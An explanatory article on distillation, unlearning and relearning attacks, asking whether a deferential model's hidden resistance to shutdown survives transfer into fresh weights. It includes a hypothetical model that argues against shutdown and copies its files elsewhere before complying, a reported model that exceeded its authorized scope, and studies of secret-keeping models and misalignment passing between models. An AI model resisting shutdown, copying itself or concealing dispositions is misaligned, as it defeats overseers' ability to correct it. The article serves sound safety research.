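# Distilling a deferential model into fresh weights: what is left behind and what passes through

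## What does it mean to transfer deference without hidden resistance?

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it mostly to cut costs, since a small student can do much of the work of a large, expensive teacher. AI safety researchers have recently become interested in it because a student trained from scratch copies the teacher's behavior without inheriting its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what a network has learned. If the teacher's weights contain something unwanted, the student might not acquire it.

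*Deference* is a model's disposition to accept correction, oversight and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Hidden resistance* is a tendency, undetected by ordinary tests, to oppose that oversight. A developer would like to pass the deference on to a new student model and discard the resistance along with the old network. Whether distillation can do that depends on the procedure, above all on where the student's weights come from.

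### A model that passes every test

In a hypothetical case, a company has a capable model that, in early trials, sometimes argues when an engineer announces a shutdown, and once or twice copies its working files elsewhere before it complies. The company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, in this case several thousand conversations in which the model stops work when asked. Afterwards it stops every time, even when testers phrase the request rudely, bury it in the middle of a long task, or offer the model excuses to carry on.

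Two different networks could produce this record. In one, the fine-tuning removed whatever had produced the arguing and the copying. In the other, the fine-tuning left all of that in place and added something that keeps it from reaching the output, at least in the situations the testers thought of. The company cannot find out which network it has by running more tests of the same kind, because the two would behave differently only in cases the tests leave out, such as after another round of fine-tuning or in response to a very odd prompt.

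In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out the following month, after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Sriram, Basil and Bueno Rebolledo reported for Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The failures in GPT-6.1 Astra showed up in testing, so they were not hidden in the sense used here. The harder case comes later, when a developer has retrained a model like that and it passes the tests.

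The invented company could keep the behaviour and discard the network by training a new network on the deferential model's outputs. The training data would contain many examples of stopping when asked and none of arguing, so the new network would have no hidden resistance, unless the outputs carry traces of things that don't appear in their content.

### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a set of prompts and texts, the *transfer data*. At every position in each text, the teacher computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and Pythia, a family of small open models common in this research, has 50,304 possible tokens. The student computes its own probabilities for the same text. A formula called the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and an optimizer changes the student's weights slightly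 to reduce the loss. This repeats over many batches until the student's probabilities are close enough to the teacher's.

The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. At a single position it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$, $p_S(v)$ is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree on every token and positive otherwise.

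Suppose a model's vocabulary had only three tokens, and it was about to reply to an engineer's message announcing a shutdown.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| Why | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.108 |
| No | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.023 |

The last column adds up to 0.234. Training raises the student's probability for "Understood" and lowers the other two, and the sum reaches zero when the two probability columns match.

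Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result to 0.348, because each gap now counts in proportion to the student's probability. Forward KL, the version in the table, mostly penalizes a student for missing something the teacher often does. Reverse KL, the swapped version, mostly penalizes it for doing something the teacher rarely does, such as answering "No" one time in ten. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained their students with forward KL in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used reverse KL for their main experiments of this type in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In those experiments the student wrote the continuations and the teacher only scored them, which is called on-policy distillation.

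In both cases the student learns from *soft labels*, the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. With *hard labels* it sees only text that the teacher sampled. At the position in the table, it would see "Understood" nine times in ten and "No" once in a hundred. Given unlimited samples, the two methods have the same training target, since the average hard-label loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Soft labels need far less data because every position gives the student the whole distribution.

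Soft labels also make it insufficient to filter the training text. A company that distrusts its teacher can search hard-label text and delete every conversation in which the model says "No". With soft labels, the teacher's 0.01 probability of "No" stays in the training signal even where the text reads well. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal names at positions where no animal appears in the text.

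Whichever labels the developer chooses, the loss compares only the outputs on the transfer data, not the weights. The student can therefore match the teacher on every token of that data and still differ considerably from it internally. Prompts outside the transfer data have no direct effect on the student.

### Where the student starts

A network's *initialization* is the set of weights it has before a given training run begins. A language model goes through several runs. Pretraining starts from random numbers and, using a large amount of text, turns them into a *base model* that can write fluently and contains a good deal of knowledge about the world. Fine-tuning then starts from the base model. When researchers compare two models "with different initializations", they may mean only that the random numbers differed before pretraining, and both models may have finished pretraining long before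 any distillation began. This ambiguity causes much confusion about the field's results, so it helps to name the possible students separately.

A *same-base student* starts from the teacher's own base model. In the invented case, the company would take the model as it was before the shutdown training and distil the deferential version into it. Teacher and student then begin with nearly the same weights, and the student already contains whatever pretraining put there, including any underlying cause of the arguing. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often improve distillation by giving the student a starting point derived from the teacher.

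A *different-base student* has also been pretrained, but from a different random initialization and perhaps on different text, at a different size, or with a different architecture. Its weights don't correspond in any simple way to the teacher's. Pretraining has already given it a concept of shutdown, and it may have acquired resistance that did not come from this teacher.

A *fresh-weights student* starts from random weights, so it must learn everything through distillation. This takes by far the most compute of any choice, nearly as much as pretraining a new model. Lee and colleagues used students of this type, with the same architecture as the teacher. Tang and colleagues started from a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned, though they call it "a fresh copy of a base model".

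The results of distillation can depend on the choice of student. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the teachers were secret-keeping models, which had a planted behaviour and a habit of denying it. When they were distilled into the instruction-tuned model they were derived from, the students admitted the behaviour significantly more often than the teachers did. Knowledge of the secret apparently transferred more readily than the tendency to conceal it. This gain largely disappeared when the student came from a different pretrained base. A same-base student is therefore more useful to an auditor trying to expose the secret, but a worse choice for a company trying to remove it.

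Researchers often train pretrained students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer resources than updating all the weights. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to add to it, so that $W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The rank $r$ is the inner dimension that $A$ and $B$ share. It limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix, and a lower rank means fewer parameters to train.

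LoRA is of little use for training a student from fresh weights, because such a student has no pretrained matrix worth preserving. But it matters for the evidence on pretrained students. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that whether a trait passes through unrelated data depends on LoRA, while Tang and colleagues observed such transfer without it.

### Suppression, removal and relearning

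*Unlearning* means trying to remove a chosen capability from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. The developer collects one set of examples of what the model should lose and another of what it should keep, then fine-tunes the model to do badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. The capability might be knowledge useful for building weapons or, in one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the ability to model Korean text.

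A model that has gone through this may do as badly on Korean as the developer wants, but as in the shutdown case, the ability may be hidden rather than gone. *Suppression* stops a model from showing a capability or disposition, while *removal* takes away the structure that supports it. Lee and colleagues argue that existing unlearning methods suppress, as does the fine-tuning developers use to discourage harmful answers on common inputs. Researchers can seldom identify the structure in the weights that supports a capability, so they have to distinguish suppression from removal by how the model behaves under pressure.

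The standard form of pressure is a *relearning attack*, a brief round of fine-tuning on the unwanted material to see how fast the capability returns. Any network will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so the test needs a baseline. The best available is an *oracle model*, trained from scratch on data with the unwanted material filtered out. If the treated model recovers its Korean much faster than the oracle learns it, some of the old capability was still there.

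Applying the test to the invented company means fine-tuning its model on a handful of transcripts in which a model evades shutdown. The comparison is harder to interpret here than with Korean, which takes a great deal of text to learn. Any model that can already plan and handle files may need only a little training to evade shutdown, whether or not it has a hidden resistance. If so, a fast relapse would not prove much.

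### Two results that seem to pull apart

Lee and colleagues found that when they distilled models with suppressed capabilities into fresh weights, the students kept the wanted behaviour and regained the unwanted capability much more slowly than the teachers did. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues showed another effect, *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher that prefers a certain animal can pass that preference to a student through data filtered to remove any reference to the animal.

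The two results seem to have opposite implications for the company. The unlearning result suggests that a student learns only the behavior shown in the teacher's outputs, so a model trained on thousands of polite shutdowns should become polite without acquiring any hidden resistance. The subliminal result suggests that outputs can also pass on traits they don't visibly show, so the resistance could be transferred through those same polite shutdowns. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment, and not just a preference for certain animals, passes from teacher to student, even in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores text that the student wrote. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* warns that a student could inherit misalignment from a dataset that contains no misaligned outputs.

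Part of the conflict goes away when the students are considered separately. The original explanation of subliminal learning relies on teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started independently. If this explanation were complete, only a same-base student would be at risk. But Tang and colleagues have since found preferences transferring between models that differ in their original random weights, pretraining text, size and architecture. All of their students had been pretrained, so the finding does not directly contradict Lee and colleagues, but it removes the simplest reason for expecting fresh weights to be safe.

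The teachers also differ. In the subliminal experiments, the teacher names its favourite animal when asked, although the transfer data never mentions it. In the unlearning experiments, the developer has trained the teacher not to show the capability even when a prompt calls for it. Hidden resistance is a disposition, like the favourite animal, so it may need far less capacity in the weights than a language does. But like the suppressed Korean, it does not show when the teacher is tested.

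## Does distillation into fresh weights remove what unlearning only hides?

Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) first tested fine-tuning under the best conditions they could arrange. Ordinary unlearning methods give a model a crude target, roughly "do badly on this, do well on that", so if the capability later comes back, a defender of these methods can blame the target. The researchers therefore trained an oracle model to provide the best available target, then trained an ordinary model to copy its outputs, a method they call *oracle matching*.

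### Oracle matching

Lee and colleagues used two settings and small models with the design of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In each setting, the *reference model* learned everything, while the oracle learned only what the researchers wanted to keep.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| To keep | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
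| To forget | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | About 100 million tokens, a quarter of them arithmetic and the rest English |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, an eighth of them addition and subtraction and the rest English |
| Test | Cross-entropy on unseen text | Accuracy on unseen problems |

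A program generated a million arithmetic problems, some as equations and some as short word problems. Addition and subtraction used numbers up to 50, multiplication and division used numbers up to 20, and no division left a remainder.

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The reference model scored 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. A score of 4.94 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about 140 tokens. The lower Korean score does not mean the model was better at Korean, because the tokenizer splits the two languages into pieces of different sizes. These models are much weaker than commercial ones, but the researchers controlled every token they were trained on, which nobody outside a developer can do with a commercial model.

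Two students then learned to copy the oracle. The *pretrained student* was the reference model itself, including its knowledge of Korean. The *fresh student* had the same architecture but random weights. Both trained on the oracle's soft labels with forward KL divergence, using the full mixture of English and Korean in one setting and of English and all four operations in the other. Because the first mixture included Korean, the students also had to reproduce the oracle's predictions on Korean text, which were those of a model that had never read Korean. In both settings the KL divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so the three models' outputs on this kind of text were nearly indistinguishable.

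Lee and colleagues then ran a relearning attack, which was 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forgotten material. In the language setting, this took about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than one percent of the Korean in the reference model's pretraining data. They ran every attack at ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step), from one millionth to one thousandth. They measured the model every five steps and recorded the best score that any of the ten runs had reached by then. A real attacker would have to pick a learning rate in advance, so this test is harsher than most attacks would be.

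The pretrained student quickly recovered its Korean and its multiplication and division. The fresh student relearned them about as slowly as the oracle did. The gap between the students appeared at every learning rate, so it does not depend on which rate the attacker chooses.

This is strong evidence that training on outputs, even perfect ones, can leave a capability in the weights. I think one more control would have made it somewhat stronger.

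The pretrained student had been trained on Korean, but it had also had more training of every kind than the fresh student, and a better-trained network might learn any new language faster. Pretraining a model on English and Japanese, matching it to the oracle, and then attacking it with Korean would show how much of the speed came from the earlier Korean training.

### How models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds

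It may seem odd that two models with the same outputs should respond so differently to the same training. The reason is visible in the formula for a training step. For a single prediction, the gradient of the cross-entropy, which tells the optimizer how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^{\top}(p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probabilities for the next token, and $y$ is the correct answer in the same form, with a 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. $J$ records how much each of the model's raw scores, from which it computes the probabilities, would change if each weight changed a little. Oracle matching gives both students the same $p$, and so the same error $p - y$, but not necessarily the same $J$. If a small change of weights is enough to bring Korean back in one network but not in the other, the first will learn it faster from the same examples.

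A network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the effect. Its output is the product $ab$, and the unwanted capability is producing the number 4. A suppressed network might have $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, where $b$ stores the skill and $a$ suppresses it. A network that never had the skill might have $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both output 0. If we then train both towards 4 by gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-4)^2$, with a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves the suppressed network's $a$ from 0 to 0.8, and its output jumps to 3.2. The same step moves the other network's $a$ to 0.02 and its output to 0.002, and that network needs 23 steps to get past 3.2.

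Distilling the suppressed network means training a student to copy its output of 0. If the student starts with two small random weights, nothing pushes $b$ towards 4. If it starts as a copy of the suppressed network, its output is already right, so the loss is zero and $b$ does not change.

Bruce Lee, the NeurIPS paper's first author, gives much the same explanation for large networks in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. On his account, pretraining builds weights that are useful for prediction in general, and each capability draws on many of them at once rather than occupying its own compartment. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure behind the capability survives, and the easiest way for the optimizer to lower the loss during an attack is to reconnect that structure to the output. The fresh student has no such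 structure to reconnect, because it learned its weights from the teacher's outputs alone, and matching those outputs did not require the machinery for Korean.

Lee admits he has no formal argument that relearning must work this way, only consistent evidence from unlearning research. He also supports his account with the early finding that subliminal learning fails between models with different initializations, which Tang and colleagues' results have since put in doubt. The oracle-matching result does not depend on that finding, because Lee and colleagues measured relearning directly.

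### Three ways to suppress a capability

Oracle matching isn't a practical method, because a developer who had an oracle could deploy it. The practical question is whether a fresh student is still slow to relearn when its teacher only imitates an oracle and was made by an unlearning method that takes little compute. Lee and colleagues tried three such methods on the reference model.

*Gradient Difference*, or GradDiff, trains the model to get worse on the forget set (the examples of what it should lose) and to stay good on the retain set (the examples of what it should keep):

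$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the correct Korean token less likely. The forget loss can rise without limit, so the formula provides no stopping point.

*Maximizing Entropy*, or MaxEnt, gives the model a definite thing to do on Korean text, which is to treat every token as equally likely:

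$$L = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

$L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities on the forget set and a uniform distribution. It is zero when the model assigns equal probability to every option.

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning*, or RMU, leaves the outputs alone and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next:

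$$L = L_{\text{misdirect}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term pushes activations on forget examples towards a random direction, and the second keeps activations on retain examples close to those of the original model. Lee and colleagues applied this method to layers 5 to 11 of their 14-layer models.

They ran each method at eight learning rates and picked the one with the best balance between keeping and forgetting. In the table, the language figures for GradDiff and MaxEnt come from the highest rate, and the arithmetic figures for GradDiff come from the rate with the widest gap between the two accuracies. The language figures for RMU cover all eight rates, from the mildest to the harshest.

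| Model | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.27 to 11.28 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

The Korean losses show how differently the methods work. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$. MaxEnt came within a tenth of that, so its model's predictions on Korean were nearly uniform. GradDiff's loss of 35.13 is far worse than uniform guessing. Its model typically gave the right token a probability below one in $10^{15}$, which requires high confidence in wrong tokens.

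The methods were also sensitive to learning rate. In the arithmetic setting, GradDiff left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83% with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, but at 1.5% with 8 × 10⁻⁶. GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for only 10 training steps in this setting, which is probably too few to have removed much of the underlying ability.

### Distilling the suppressed model

In *Unlearn-and-Distill*, the developer first suppresses the capability with one of these methods, then uses the suppressed model to teach a student with the same architecture and random initial weights. Lee and colleagues distilled with forward KL on the pretraining data and trained the student for as many steps as the original model.

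That data included all the Korean. Nobody had to find it and remove it, because a MaxEnt teacher gave nearly the same probability to every token on a Korean page. The student trained on about a billion tokens of Korean and learned that any token might come next. On English pages, the teacher's probabilities still carried its knowledge of English, and the student learned from them. Filtering the data would have meant labelling all of it, whereas Lee and colleagues report that the suppression stage needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

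The researchers then ran the same 500-step attacks on three groups of models: those that had only gone through unlearning, the distilled students, and models trained from scratch on filtered data. With all three methods and in both settings, the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers. In some cases their learning curves came close to those of the models trained on filtered data. The improvement held both at the attacker's best learning rate and on average across all learning rates. The attacks were severe enough that even an oracle ended up solving about half of the multiplication and division problems, so "robust" here means that recovering the skill takes roughly as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

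### Why RMU did worse in arithmetic

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the distilled student was still more robust than the model that had only gone through unlearning, but by a smaller margin than with GradDiff or MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues trace this to the teacher. After RMU, it solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, which it was meant to keep solving, and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, which it was meant to forget. After MaxEnt, the figures were 80% and 1.3%.

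The second fault probably did the damage. The student trains on multiplication problems along with everything else, so it learns from any information about the answers that remains in the teacher's outputs. Accuracy understates how much remains. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4, it gets the problem wrong, but the student still learns to give the right answer 0.3. MaxEnt guards against this directly, because a teacher's outputs contain no information about the answer when its probability is spread evenly. RMU scrambles the activations but doesn't directly constrain the outputs.

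The size of the leak is uncertain. Every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 0.25%, so the researchers probably scored samples of 400 problems. If so, the RMU teacher solved 27 and the MaxEnt teacher 5. Some of the 27 may be luck. Every quotient in the data lies between 1 and 20, so a model that could no longer divide but still answered with a number in that range would be right about one time in twenty.

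The explanation also does not fit the language results very well. RMU balanced forgetting and retention poorly there too. Even its mildest setting damaged the model's English more than the other methods did at their harshest, and it left the Korean loss at 7.27, much better than guessing. Yet Lee and colleagues report no similar shortfall for the distilled student on the language task. Incomplete unlearning in the teacher may matter more in arithmetic because multiplication overlaps with addition much more than Korean does with English. The student has already learned numbers, equations and the form of the word problems from addition, so a few hints about multiplication could help a lot.

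### Is this data filtering by another name?

A sceptic could describe Unlearn-and-Distill as a compute-intensive way to filter data. The suppressed teacher works like a classifier, giving normal probabilities where the text looks harmless and noise where it looks like the forget set. A developer could instead train an actual classifier on the same few labels, blank out whatever it flags, and pretrain a new model on the rest. If the two procedures are equivalent, distillation itself adds nothing, and the benefit comes entirely from training random weights on clean targets.

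The description seems about right for Korean and English, but it fails when the unwanted knowledge appears in harmless text. For example, a classifier that looks for Korean would let through an English sentence that ends "the Korean word for water is". A teacher that has learned to produce noise on Korean pages would also let it through, and may still give the correct next word a high probability. The student would then learn a Korean word from an English sentence.

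In a small preliminary test, researchers took a model trained on simple children's stories, suppressed its ability to tell stories involving trees, and distilled it into a small student. The student relearned about trees easily, which a model trained on filtered stories would not have done. In a related test, they filtered the forget material out of the transfer data, but the student still did well on that material. The same filter worked in the language setting, where the kept and forgotten texts have little in common. Tree stories overlap almost entirely with other stories, and the teacher's predictions on one contain a lot of information about the other.

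For a company that wants a deferential model, the stories are the closer comparison. A conversation in which a model stops when asked and one in which it stalls can be the same for twenty turns. They share vocabulary, setting and most of their reasoning, and may differ only in the teacher's probabilities at a few tokens near the end.

### From Korean to a working assistant

Lee and colleagues suppressed capabilities in plain pretrained models and distilled them on pretraining text into students that started from random weights, so none of the students was an assistant. Deference comes from the later stages of training, when a developer turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. A company that wanted to pass it on would have to distil after those stages, on data where deference can show. In his essay, Lee speculates that the method should also work on models that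 only pretend to be safe, but the experiments included no such model.

The researchers also did not test a disposition, such as resisting shutdown. If a capable model needs only a little training to evade shutdown, an oracle would learn to do so almost as fast as a model that already had the habit. Comparing how fast the two learn, which worked well for Korean, would then show little difference. Unlearn-and-Distill also needs a forget set. The researchers could collect Korean documents because they knew what they wanted to remove, but a developer who has never seen the model resist shutdown has no examples to train against.

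The remaining gap is scale. The largest student to start from random weights had 300 million parameters, and its teacher was trained on about 100 million tokens. Lee and colleagues also tested one pretrained model that other people use, Gemma-2-2B, on knowledge relevant to weapons. But that student started from a partly damaged copy of the teacher, so the result is little evidence about fresh weights. A much larger student might be better at reconstructing knowledge the teacher suppresses, using hints that a 300-million-parameter model would miss. It might also relearn faster because it learns everything faster, but then its oracle would too.

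## How much of the old network has to be destroyed?

A developer that has just paid to pretrain a model will not want to pay nearly as much again for a fresh student. Lee and colleagues' method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), falls between fine-tuning the old network and throwing it away. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. More damage brings the student closer to a fresh start but requires more training.

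### Damage and repair

UNDO starts from a suppressed model. Lee and colleagues used the one that MaxEnt had produced. This model is the teacher. The student is a copy of it, in which every weight changes according to

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the old weight and $N$ is a random number from Xavier initialization, a standard method for setting starting weights that uses smaller numbers in larger matrices. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales $N$. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh network.

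When Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods, they set $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Take a weight of 0.050 in one of the 100-million-parameter model's feed-forward matrices, which have 320 inputs and 1,280 outputs. For a matrix of that size the recipe picks numbers between about −0.061 and 0.061. If it picks −0.040, the new weight is

$$0.4 \times 0.050 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times (-0.040) = 0.020 - 0.0024 = 0.0176$$

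At this setting, the "noise" step mostly shrinks the weights. With $\beta = 1$, the same draw would have given −0.004 and flipped the weight's sign.

Shrinking every weight still breaks a language model, because the effects are uneven. Each attention layer determines which earlier tokens to draw on by multiplying two quantities that both depend on weights. If every weight shrinks to 0.4 of its old size, each quantity also shrinks to 0.4 for the same input, so their product falls to 0.16.

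Distillation then trains the damaged copy to match the suppressed model, as in Unlearn-and-Distill. Training stops when the copy reaches 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the data.

The two-weight network from the discussion of oracle matching illustrates why partial damage might help. Its suppressed version had $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, and one step of retraining brought its output to 3.2. Shrinking the weights by $\alpha = 0.6$ without noise leaves $b$ at 1.6, and the network then needs seven steps to get past 3.2, compared with 23 for the network that never had the skill.

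But shrinking alone destroys very little information. Multiplying the weight of 0.0176 by 2.5 gives 0.044, close to the original 0.050, and with $\beta = 0$ the same multiplication would restore every weight exactly. If UNDO removes anything permanently, it must do so during the repair, when the optimizer moves the weights away from a scaled copy of the old ones. Lee and colleagues do not report how far the weights move.

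### What partial damage buys

To compare settings, Lee and colleagues measured how much of the gap between plain unlearning and data filtering UNDO closes:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearning only}}}{P_{\text{data filtering}} - P_{\text{unlearning only}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten material after a relearning attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack brings multiplication and division back to 80% accuracy in the model that was only unlearned, 50% in a model trained on filtered data, and 56% in the UNDO model. The robustness is then (56 − 80) ÷ (50 − 80) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the damage and repair added no robustness, and a score of 1 means that the attack recovered no more than it would from a model never trained on the material. The compute measure is the number of training steps UNDO took divided by the number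 needed to train on filtered data.

The researchers tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. Robustness and compute rose together as $\alpha$ increased. The relationship between them was roughly linear in the language setting, where even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. In the arithmetic setting, the improvement was small until $\alpha$ reached 0.55, possibly because the repair has to restore addition and some of what it rebuilds is also useful for multiplication.

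A separate sweep in the language setting varied both $\alpha$ and the noise scale. The noise scale made a clear difference only at $\alpha = 0.1$, where standard noise helped somewhat. Otherwise $\alpha$ determined both how slowly the student relearned and how long the repair took.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of training on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and, as with Unlearn-and-Distill, labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving in labels is more impressive than the saving in compute. The compute figure excludes training the original model, so a developer who knew in advance what to exclude, and could find it all, would do better to filter the data first. The stopping rule also lowers the figure, since the last few percent of a model's quality usually take the longest to train.

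Training steps are also a rough measure of compute. Each distillation step runs the teacher as well as the student, which adds about a third to the step's compute if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass. In the language setting, batch size creates an error in the other direction, because each distillation step covered 240 pieces of text and each pretraining step covered 400.

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with other methods designed to resist relearning. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) looks for weights where small changes do not reverse the forgetting. *Representation noising* (RepNoise) scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. Both lost much of their effect as the relearning attack grew from 40 steps to 500, while UNDO resisted relearning much better at both lengths.

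### Hazardous knowledge in a real model

For a more realistic test than their own small models allowed, the researchers tried to remove knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They targeted the knowledge covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security that stand in for dangerous expertise.

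The forget set was difficult to prepare because the benchmark's hazardous and harmless texts differ in many ways unrelated to danger. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to tell the texts apart by those differences and still answer the hazardous questions, so they had another model write questions and answers from both kinds of text. The two resulting sets differed mainly in subject.

They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. The attackers tried seven configurations, each at several learning rates. Some mixed hazardous text with harmless text, some used questions and answers, and some shrank the weights by a further 5% before fine-tuning, which worked especially well against RepNoise. None of the configurations enlarged the weights, the obvious way to reverse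 UNDO's shrinking.

UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in biology and computer security, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other robust methods reached a similar balance between forgetting and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had with Korean and arithmetic.

More damage would presumably have given more robustness, but the repair could not keep up:

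| Damage ($\alpha$, with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Each MMLU question has four options, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ the repaired model did no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues blame undertraining. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues repaired it with 300 million, or 0.015% as many. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed about 35% of their pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. If Gemma-2-2B also needed 35%, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what it got. The actual runs took about seven hours on one GPU, so the longer repair would take nearly two years on the same machine or about a week on a hundred of them, which the company that trained the model could afford.

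The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training for longer. They also lacked Gemma's original data and used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations, so some of the loss may come from what that mixture left out. It is also unclear whether the 35% figure carries over to larger models, because a model that can pass exams has much more ability to rebuild than the small language model, which had only a little English.

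### Can unlearning be robust without retraining?

Bruce Lee has since drawn a stronger conclusion than the paper did. He argues that robust unlearning is possible only if the network is damaged enough, and that even then it isn't guaranteed. How much damage is enough probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and the kind of capability being removed, so a developer still has to repair the model and attack it to find out.

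In the two-weight example, suppose $b$ also helped the network with something it was supposed to keep. The repair would push $b$ back up, and the unwanted skill would again be easy to relearn despite the damage.

Lee concludes that robust unlearning may not be possible with little compute. Because capabilities share weights, the compute needed to remove one grows with how much of the network has to be reorganized. He allows that suppression may be enough against weak attackers, and that sparse networks whose parts people can interpret might be an exception.

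Other groups have kept looking for methods that need little compute. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that one common method leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its training loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. The survey also describes an attack that alters the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. The attack brought accuracy on the WMDP biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

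A more detailed diagnosis comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and ranked the directions in which those activations varied. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifted activations along these, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the shift. Changes along the minor directions were much harder to reverse. Their theoretical analysis gives the recovered share of the change in direction $k$ as approximately

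$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change in a dominant direction in 10 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 10 steps would reverse only 2%. But 500 steps would reverse 68%, and 1,000 would reverse 90%. On this formula alone, unlearning in minor directions buys time in proportion to how minor they are.

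Xiao and colleagues give a second reason the change might last. Dominant directions encode what many texts on a topic have in common, so every example in an attack pushes them the same way. Minor directions encode details specific to single examples, so the pushes from different examples tend to cancel. An attacker who has related texts, but not the exact ones the model forgot, would then struggle to restore those details however much they trained the model.

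Their method removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which forces the forgetting into the minor directions. The best version also uses two existing techniques. One pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values, and the other, called CIR, filters common directions out of the weight updates.
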